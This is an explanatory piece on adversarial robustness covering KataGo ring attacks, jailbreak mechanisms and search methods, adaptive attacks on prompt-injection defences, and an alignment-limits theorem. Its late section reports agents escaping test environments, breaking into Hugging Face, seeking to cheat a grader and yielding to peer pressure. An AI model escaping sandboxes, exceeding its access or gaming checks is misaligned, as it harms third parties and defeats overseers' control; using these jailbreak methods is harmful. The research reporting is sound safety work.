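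A perfect score on this test is therefore impossible, because some of the answers it counts as correct no longer are. The result also differs from the earlier experiments, in which attacks on ordinary networks hardly affected people who had time to look. Bartoldson and colleagues cite other work showing that people are easier to fool with pictures designed to fool a robust network than with those designed to fool an ordinary one. This suggests that adversarial training makes networks rely on patterns more like the ones people use.

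Weaknesses in both figures make the close match at 90% less impressive. The human figure comes from three people who helped build the network, and it does not measure people's worst case, nor did the earlier experiments. The formula's limit is an extrapolation far beyond any computation the team ran. The team estimates that reaching human level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, up to a billion times fewer. More computing power alone will not close the gap, though a more efficient training method might.

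### A superhuman system that loses to a bad player

Image classifiers may be a poor guide to more capable systems, because most are not clearly better than people and ordinary training never exposes them to an opponent. The best Go programs, by contrast, clearly play better than people and train against an opponent.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, and a search to explore where those moves might lead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its opponent was always as strong as it was and trying to win. In theory,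 an idealised version of this training leads to play that nobody can exploit.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights, so this was a grey-box attack. The attacking program started with random weights, played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A program that loses every game has little to learn from, so they started it against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, they moved it on to stronger versions and then to versions with more search.

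The first attack exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. The attacker created positions in which KataGo passed while it was behind on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. Training a new attacker against the patched program revealed a much more serious weakness.

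The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a smaller group of the attacker's own stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game. Often it collapses only one move before the capture, when KataGo can no longer save the ring. KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate it is much stronger than any human player. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

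Human amateurs beat the attacker, so its wins against KataGo don't come from superior skill at Go. More search helps KataGo but doesn't remove the weakness. With ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

Without further training, the attacking program won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People used its strategy much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and learned to play the strategy by hand. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. A human professional given that handicap would almost never lose. Other players later used ring attacks to beat several more programs.

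The 14% figure therefore measures the computation needed to find the weakness. Once it was public, a skilled player could exploit it without any computation. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo heavily since 2019, but they weren't trying to break it, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness before.

### Three attempts to defend Go programs

A robust system should be easier to build for Go than for image recognition. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out that an attacker has only a limited choice of legal moves and that robustness in Go need not reduce ordinary playing strength. The researchers also had a known weakness to fix, one that people can explain to a beginner in a few minutes. They tested three defences and trained new attackers against each defended program, because holding off the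 old attacker would not show that the weakness was gone.

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022, starting a small share of training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with a ring attack under way. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. After more training against the defended program, which took 8% of the computation spent on the defence, the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variant of its old strategy. A newly trained attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

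For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. With modest search, each new version of KataGo usually beat every attacker it had already met. The final version still lost often to the last attacker, which had used 26% as much computation. It also lost to a separate attacker that had used less than 5% and had never seen the intermediate versions. That attacker won only 4% of games, however, when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move.

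The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. Its developer had suggested that such a network might assess a group's safety with a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached a professional level, but a retrained attacker beat it with ring attacks too. Even without retraining, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against it when it used 512 visits per move.

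| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Training on ring positions | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

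Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences fail because they generalise badly. The new ring attacks differ from the old ones in the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. People barely notice these differences and find every version about equally easy to stop. The defended programs learned to handle the versions they had trained on but still misjudged the others. Since changing the type of network did not help, the researchers suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against a copy of itself may never explore certain positions, and may learn a way of judging groups that is wrong in positions neither copy creates.

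The defences increased the resources needed for an attack, especially when the defender searched more. Defending against any fixed attack took little effort, but real attackers can adapt.

### Language models of different sizes

A system with broader knowledge than a Go program might generalise better from the attacks it has seen. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) examined how robustness changes with the size of a language model. The researchers used ten models from the Pythia family, with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights, and several from the newer Qwen2.5 family, with up to 14 billion. They turned most of them into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam or judging whether a film review is positive. A classifier's answer is clearly right or wrong, and even the smallest models did well on most of these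 tasks, so successful attacks did not simply reflect a lack of ability.

The main attack adds ten tokens (words or word fragments) to the end of a text. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so the attacker uses the gradient to find promising single-token swaps, tries them, keeps the best one and repeats. A spam email with ten strange tokens at the end is still spam, but the classifier may now label it legitimate. Howe and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts that the model misclassifies after the attack.

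Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task of picking the longer of two words, size made no difference. An earlier account of the project, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, reports that random differences in training could outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size, and sometimes that of a tenfold increase.

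The results were clearer when the researchers trained the models on successful attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but each example took so much more computation that smaller models needed less computation overall to protect. Larger models also generalised better to attacks they had not seen. In the early experiments, the researchers trained models on a weak version of the attack and tested them on a version that ran three times as long. On film reviews, the stronger attack succeeded less than 20% of the time against larger models after ten rounds of training, compared with about 50% for smaller ones. In a harder test, they trained models only on attacks that added random words, then attacked them with words chosen by gradient. Only the larger models clearly benefited from the training. They may have learned a general rule, such as ignoring suspicious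 words at the end of a text.

This kind of generalisation was missing in Go, but the comparison is not quite fair to the Go programs. Every attack in these tests added words at the end, so one simple rule would stop most of them. That rule would not stop an attacker who rephrased the whole email.

Howe and colleagues also compared what each side has to spend. For an attacker who wants to succeed 2% of the time on the spam task, they plotted the computation needed against the computation the developer had spent on adversarial training. The points follow roughly this relationship:

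attack computation ∝ (defence computation)ˢ

For every model size tested, when a developer doubled the computation used for defence, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation to keep succeeding as often. The attacker might need only 1.4 times as much, for example. If both sides double their computation, attacks therefore succeed more often.

The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and the researchers suggest that large enough models could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. That would be an important reversal, but so far it is an extrapolation from models that were small even at the time. The comparison also leaves out several practical factors. A developer does adversarial training once, while this attack has to start again for each text, which favours the developer. But an attacker who finds wording that works on many requests can reuse it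 without searching again. Companies also put filters around the models they release, and these experiments had none.

### What this implies for more capable systems

KataGo shows that ability alone is not enough. It plays far better than any person and learned entirely by playing against an opponent, yet it still makes a blunder that amateurs avoid. The spam results show that size alone does not guarantee robustness in language models either. One objection is that neither system has much general understanding, and that a more capable one would understand a ring attack after a single explanation, as people do. The way larger language models handled unfamiliar attacks gives this objection some support. But greater ability can also create new weaknesses. Howe and colleagues cite Anil and others (2024), who show that attacks which fill a long prompt with examples often work better against larger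 models.

The best-supported claim is that greater ability helps when developers also invest in defence. Larger language models get more protection from each attack they train on, and a Go program that has trained on attacks and can also search deeply is hard to beat. Howe and colleagues cite Zaremba and others (2025), who similarly report that language models become more robust when they can compute for longer before answering. Even so, none of these systems came close to being secure against a new attack designed for it.

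We don't yet know whether the gap will ever close. The record so far is discouraging, but the predicted limit for image classifiers applies to one training method, and several alternatives for Go are largely untested against this kind of attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting a program keep learning while someone is trying to exploit it. They also think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on enough different attacks. The obstacle was the computation needed to find new attacks, which was 18 times what it took to train KataGo to resist them. More efficient ways of finding attacks would help developers build better defences, but outside attackers could use them too.

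## How jailbreaks get past a language model's safety training

A language model gains nearly all its knowledge in the first phase of training, by predicting the next word. Safety training comes later and uses far less data. People, or another AI system, compare possible replies to a request, and the training makes the preferred reply more likely. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, describes the effect as an increase in the odds of safe replies over unsafe ones.

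Safety training makes a harmful reply less likely but doesn't remove the knowledge behind it. Suppose a model answers a certain harmful request half the time before safety training and once in ten thousand times afterwards. It can still write the answer, and it needs much of the same knowledge for harmless work. For example, a model can't warn people which cleaning products to keep apart unless it knows which ones produce poisonous gas when mixed. A jailbreak makes the harmful answer likely again. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, point out that this differs from fooling an image classifier, because the attacker draws out an ability the model has instead of causing a mistake.

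### Two ways safety training fails

Wei and colleagues propose two explanations for why jailbreaks work, the first of which they call competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and most requests let it do all three. A jailbreak makes refusing conflict with the other two aims. Some jailbreaks get the model to begin its reply by agreeing. It will then probably go on to answer, because in ordinary text a refusal seldom follows agreement. Others tell the model not to use the usual wording of a refusal. Role-play jailbreaks often do both, through a long list of instructions about how a character speaks.

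Wei and colleagues checked that the content of these instructions mattered. When they replaced the agreeable opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers. When they reversed the rules about wording to encourage apologies, the model answered none of the harmful requests in their test set.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation, in which safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model understands. In the first phase of training, a model learns rare languages, ciphers and data formats. Safety training consists mostly of ordinary requests in ordinary language, so the model may answer a harmful request in an unusual form because it never learned to refuse it in that form. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, for example, could follow requests written in an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Jailbreaks of this type also use translation,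 synonyms for sensitive words, unusual output formats, or many unrelated requests surrounding the harmful one.

Later researchers have built on this second explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies jailbreaks by the kinds of language a model meets in training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for the explanation from compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist individually.

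Wei and colleagues tested their attacks on 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and on 317 more that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 both refused when asked directly. Attacks based on the two explanations succeeded on all 32 and on more than 96% overall. The scoring was lenient, since it counted any reply on the forbidden topic, accurate or not, and the models date from early 2023. But OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than its predecessor, so the model was still open to indirect requests despite a large improvement on direct ones.

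Wei and colleagues think scale alone won't make models less vulnerable to jailbreaks. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, however large it is, and a larger model may understand even more kinds of input that its safety training missed. They conclude that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't decode a cipher can't block a request written in it. This means that safety training has to grow along with the model, but it is compatible with Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models generalise better from attacks they have trained on.

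### Searching for a jailbreak automatically

People found the early jailbreaks by trial and error, but software can search for them too. The attacker chooses a target reply t, which may be only the opening words of a harmful answer, and looks for extra text s to add to the request x:

choose s to maximise log p(t | x + s)

This attack works like the one on images, but it changes words instead of pixels and raises the probability of a chosen reply instead of the loss on the correct label. If the chosen reply opens by agreeing to the request, the software exploits competing objectives without anyone having to think of a trick.

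Searching for an attack is much harder in text than in pictures, because an attacker can't change a token slightly. The gradient shows how the output would respond to a small change in the numbers that represent a token inside the model, but the attacker has to replace the token with a different one, and the gradient may be a poor guide to the effect of such a large change. The number of possibilities is also enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of 20 tokens.

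GCG, the best-known gradient method for text, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find 20 tokens, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). By comparison, Bartoldson and colleagues used ten gradient steps per picture in adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable. Skilled people regularly find jailbreaks that software misses, whereas simple algorithms break image defences far better than any person could.

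The slowness of attack searches such as GCG also hinders defenders, because it makes their best tool, adversarial training, impractical. Adversarial training needs new attacks at every step, and generating them with GCG would take an enormous amount of computation for a large language model. Several defences instead train the model on a collection of attacks prepared in advance.

### Success after many attempts

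An attacker can also succeed without optimisation, by trying many random variations of a request. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, randomly changed the spelling and capitals of a harmful request, sent it to a model, and repeated this until the model gave a harmful answer or they reached 10,000 attempts. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and people reviewed the answers that an automatic grader had marked as harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked each one once, unaltered. The attack succeeded on 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000.

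Random typing errors can get a harmful request past a language model's safety training, even though random noise hardly ever fools an image classifier. One reason is that the model picks its words partly at random, and an attacker needs only one success in thousands of attempts. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, the model gave a harmful answer only about 30% of the time on average. The typing errors also matter, since repeating the original request unchanged worked much less well.

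On most of the models tested, the success rate S after N attempts roughly followed a power law:

−log S = a · N⁻ᵇ

The left side is zero when every request has succeeded, and it increases as S falls. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 0.89 after 100 attempts and 0.25 after 10,000. A hundredfold increase in attempts therefore divided it by about 3.6, which makes b about 0.28. On this curve, each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by about 1.9, so the success rate would be 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000.

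This slow progress is surprising because the chance of failing on any single request shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)ᴺ. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that individual requests do behave this way, and that the power law appears only in the average, because some requests are far harder than others. Suppose three requests have success probabilities of one in ten, one in a thousand and one in 100,000. After 100 attempts at each, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on the first but probably not on the other two, and the average success rate is 37%. After 10,000 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on the second as well but probably not on the third, and the average is 70%.

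Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law. Attacks on it succeeded for every request within the allowed number of attempts, so no very hard requests slowed the curve, and the success rate rose faster than on the other models.

Researchers have since disputed the exact shape of the curve. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a model in which a weak push towards unsafe replies gives a power law, while a strong push makes the remaining failures shrink exponentially. Biroli argues that there is no clean power law, because b slowly increases with the number of attempts. Biroli also attributes the reported exponential stage to the limited number of requests in the test sets. If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to early attempts will underestimate how often a very persistent attacker succeeds. Hughes and colleagues saw such underestimates for the models that were easiest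 to break. Biroli tested only small open models, with 3 to 9 billion weights.

The 2024 figures are weak evidence about products on sale now. Hughes and colleagues switched off the optional safety filter on Google's Gemini models, and a company that monitors accounts could notice an account sending thousands of garbled copies of one forbidden request.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

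Researchers who publish defences for language models often report that hardly any attacks got through. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve of these defences in October 2025 and presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. For most of the twelve, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Three of the defences add instructions or reminders to the prompt. Three train the model on known attacks. Four are filters, which are separate networks that screen for malicious text. The last two use a hidden check, such as a secret phrase the model should repeat if nothing has interfered with it. Ten of the tests involved prompt injection and two involved jailbreaks, so the study provides more evidence about injected instructions than about users who want forbidden help.

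The researchers attacked each defence with whichever of their methods they expected to work best:

- a gradient search similar to GCG
- a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which tries a prompt, sees the result and learns from its score
- an evolutionary search, in which one language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts and another rates the results from 1 to 10
- a contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes

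The rating from 1 to 10 does the job that the loss does in attacks on images, by showing which failed attempts came close.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Of the two jailbreak defences, Circuit Breakers failed every time and RPO failed 98% of the time. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported success rate of 2%, which rose to 96% with the evolutionary search. The filter PIGuard did best, failing 71% of the time.

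The table gives success rates for two models, with and without added defences, on one set of simulated agent tasks. The fixed attack is a standard injection template that comes with the test. The evolutionary search could make up to 800 queries per task.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
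| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (instructions) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (instructions) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini results show how misleading a fixed attack can be. The template never worked on this model, even with no added defence, so a developer who installed PromptGuard and ran the same test would have seen a perfect score. The evolutionary search succeeded 75% of the time with or without PromptGuard. Some defences did help, and Spotlighting cut the search's success rate to 47%, but Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would raise the rate against GPT-5 Mini.

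PIGuard did better, but it also blocked so much harmless text that Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% with no defence. A filter that strict would be hard to sell, and a more lenient setting might stop fewer attacks.

Human contestants did better than the automated search. At least one contestant broke each of the 29 setups that both attacked, while the search broke 69% of them. Most individual submissions failed, however. When MELON protected GPT-5, between 1% and 2.4% of submissions worked. A developer could fairly report that the system had stopped nearly every attack, even though a determined group would still have succeeded.

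A test with a fixed list of old attacks therefore mainly shows whether a defence can stop those attacks. Even a strong general method like GCG is a weak test if nobody has adjusted it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues want developers to give attackers full details of the defence, a large computing budget and help from skilled people. They also warn against relying on automatic grading. In one of their own tests, the attacking model learned to get a high score by repeating a phrase many times, so the score was not a useful measure of the defence. They checked all their reported successes by hand.

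The study does not show that every possible defence will fail. The researchers left out systems that settle an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen tasks. Such systems suit only a limited range of work, however. The researchers also did not set out to measure how much effort an attacker would need to get past each defence, which matters a great deal for the safeguards around commercial products.

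### What the theorem on alignment proves

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, approach the question mathematically. They treat a model's output P as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. Safety training makes α small. Each sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). The theorem assumes that the ill-behaved part has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the two parts remain distinguishable, meaning that in text generated by P₋, the logarithm of the ratio of each new sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ is on average greater than β.

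If α is above zero and these assumptions hold, then for any small ε some prompt will bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

In the proof, the prompt consists of text that the ill-behaved part, P₋, would produce. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by about eᵝ. The model bases its predictions on the preceding text, so after enough of these sentences it continues in the same manner.

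Suppose α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.01. The formula gives 5.3, so six sentences are enough. If further safety training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about 1.4 more sentences. These values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimate for Meta's Llama models. Under additional assumptions, they also prove that a protective instruction at the start of the prompt forces the attacker to write more but does not prevent the attack. The same is true of choosing the best of several replies.

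They tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat. No one can extract the ill-behaved part of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to express the unwanted behaviour and used it as a stand-in. When prompted with about three sentences of the copy's text, the original model began to behave the same way. They also conjecture, based on some evidence, that safety training reduces α while increasing β, which would make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger on purpose.

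Any model's output can be written as a mixture, but the theorem assumes that one part of the mixture behaves badly after every possible prompt and stays easy to tell apart from the rest. Real models may not contain such a part. If training removed a behaviour completely, α would be zero and the theorem would not apply. The theorem also covers only a model with fixed weights, not a separate filter that can block any reply. The experiments tested agreeableness and opposition to immigration, so they show a change in the attitudes a model expresses, not whether it would give accurate help with a weapon.

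The theorem's main limitation is that it proves a jailbreak prompt exists without proving that an attacker could find one with reasonable effort. Wolf and colleagues reply that their method constructs such prompts with reasonable effort. But the method requires text from a model that already behaves badly, and in their test that model was a modified copy of the target. An attacker who already has a badly behaved model as capable as the target has little reason to jailbreak the target. The experiment does not show whether text from a much weaker model would work.

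The same distinction applies in cryptography. Anyone could break most ciphers by trying every key, but the ciphers are secure because nobody has enough computing power to do so. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence offers no comparable protection if a cluster of ordinary graphics chips can break it in a day. In their agent tests, the typical successful search needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. Better safeguards might force attackers to make vastly more queries, and Wolf and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out.

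## Whether brittle systems are too weak to be dangerous

Some people find these failures reassuring. They argue that AI this easy to break is too weak to do serious harm. To them, a Go program that loses stones to a capture amateurs would avoid does not look like a threat to humanity, and neither does a chatbot that breaks its rules when someone misspells a request.

Some people argue that adversarial errors show today's AI systems are too weak to be dangerous. On this view, a classifier that had learned what a panda is would not call one a gibbon after an invisible change to the picture. If today's systems only imitate understanding, a machine that could outwit people may be decades away, and by then it may no longer make such mistakes. Until then, a long and dangerous plan would give an unreliable system many chances to fail, and no sensible organisation would give such a system power over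 anything important.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that unreliability limits AI's effects. They don't rely on adversarial examples, and they expect AI to become far more advanced. But they compare it to electricity, which took decades to raise productivity because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. They describe a "capability-reliability gap" between what AI can do and what people can depend on it to do. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road are dangerous, which limited how far each round of testing could go beyond the last. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours. They also think that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, so even very rapid progress in the laboratory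 would leave society time to adapt.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a plan has 100 steps, an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the plan. The chance of finishing is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a system has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 500 steps without a mistake is less than 1%. This is the best argument that an unreliable system can't carry out a complicated plan, but it assumes that any mistake ruins the plan. People also make mistakes in long projects, but they still finish many of those projects because they notice the mistakes and fix them.

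The table shows how checking and extra copies change the figure, if each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong. An agent that notices a mistake redoes the step once. When several copies of the agent work on the plan, only one needs to succeed.

| Method | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checking | 37% | 0.7% |
| One attempt, agent notices half its mistakes | 60% | 8% |
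| One attempt, agent notices 90% of its mistakes | 90% | 58% |
| Ten copies working separately | 99% | 6% |
| Ten copies sharing progress every 100 steps | 99% | 95% |

As with repeated jailbreak attempts, the chance that every copy fails shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows. At least one of ten copies is therefore almost certain to finish the short plan, but running ten barely improves the odds of finishing the long one, because each copy has to get through all 500 steps by itself. If the copies share progress, all ten can continue from the point where any one of them completes a stage of 100 steps, and the plan fails only if every copy fails at the same stage.

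These figures assume that the agent can tell success from failure and that failure has minor consequences. A thief who tries the doors of parked cars can succeed even if nearly all of them are locked. But a surgeon can't start again on the same patient, and a conspirator who approaches the wrong person may not get a second chance. Copies of one model also have the same weights, so if a step depends on something the model always gets wrong, every copy will fail at it.

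### Failure under attack and failure in ordinary use

This calculation depends on the error rate in ordinary work, which adversarial examples don't measure. KataGo beat nearly everyone for years despite its weakness to ring attacks. The flaw didn't help players who didn't know about it, and KataGo could beat them whether or not it truly understood Go. A dangerous AI with a flaw like this would be weak only against someone who had found the flaw and could use it.

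Failures that happen without an attacker are better evidence for the argument that brittle systems are too weak to be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. The tool partly relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which helped it identify cases in old records but not predict cases that no doctor had yet spotted.

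METR's *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025) reports a milder example from programming. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, looked at code that agents had written for real software projects. It estimated that code that passed every human-written test still needed another 26 minutes of work on average before a project could accept it, about a third of the time the original programmers had taken to do the whole job. METR calls the estimate very rough, and models have improved a good deal since.

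### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI showed how much damage an unreliable system can do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several of its models could hack by having each agent break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but some escaped their test environments. Over several days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained login details and a limited amount of private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

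Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

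The whole effort was wasted as far as OpenAI's task was concerned. Within hours, the agents had found a way to calculate the hidden codes without breaking into anything, and submitting those codes would have earned them a perfect score. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that a grader would check their records and reject any code they had obtained by cheating. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get round a check that OpenAI wasn't using, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the check worked.

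The agents also coordinated badly at times. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that announced a high-stakes step and left about 40 seconds for objections. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent and triggered an unintended action. OpenAI describes one that wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline.

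None of this prevented the break-in, because the conditions suited an unreliable attacker. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, failed attempts usually had little consequence, and the agents could easily tell whether a stolen password worked. They also shared their progress. When one found a weakness at Hugging Face, hundreds of others began using it within hours. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long time.

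Some of the agents' failings made the incident worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Many tasks had no legitimate solution. Agents that were stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, which led them to Hugging Face. The agent that gave way to pressure from other agents after reading "GO" was easy to manipulate, and this added to the number of attackers.

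The incident is weaker evidence about the products people normally use. The agents ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI found afterwards that its normal ChatGPT setup can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. It also believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved that monitoring with this incident in mind, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine how well safeguards work, so their report does not confirm either claim.

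The damage was also limited, and an AI can retry a hack more easily than most plans, such as those that depend on winning over particular people or on slow laboratory work. Still, this was not an isolated case of misconduct. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

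### How long a task models can finish

The time horizon, METR's best-known measure of ability, also measures reliability. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

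How useful a given horizon is depends on how often the user can afford to fail. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and, for simplicity, that it is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task. The longest task it can do with success rate q is then

16 hours × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

A company that needs 99% reliability could trust this model only with tasks of up to about 14 minutes. An attacker with hundreds of copies might settle for a 1% success rate, which allows tasks of up to about 106 hours. METR's curve has a different shape, so the exact numbers would differ, but a model can be too unreliable for a company to use and still be useful for an attack.

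METR has warned that time-horizon figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its older tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review article, explains that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement than on programming. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

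This is the best current evidence for the reassuring view, and the behavior of the OpenAI agents is consistent with it. They were good at getting into servers but bad at judging whether they had any reason to. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding will take much more work.

Growth in time horizons can also give a false impression of steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For tasks that take a person between about 2 and 30 minutes, the length of the task makes little difference to how hard it is for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

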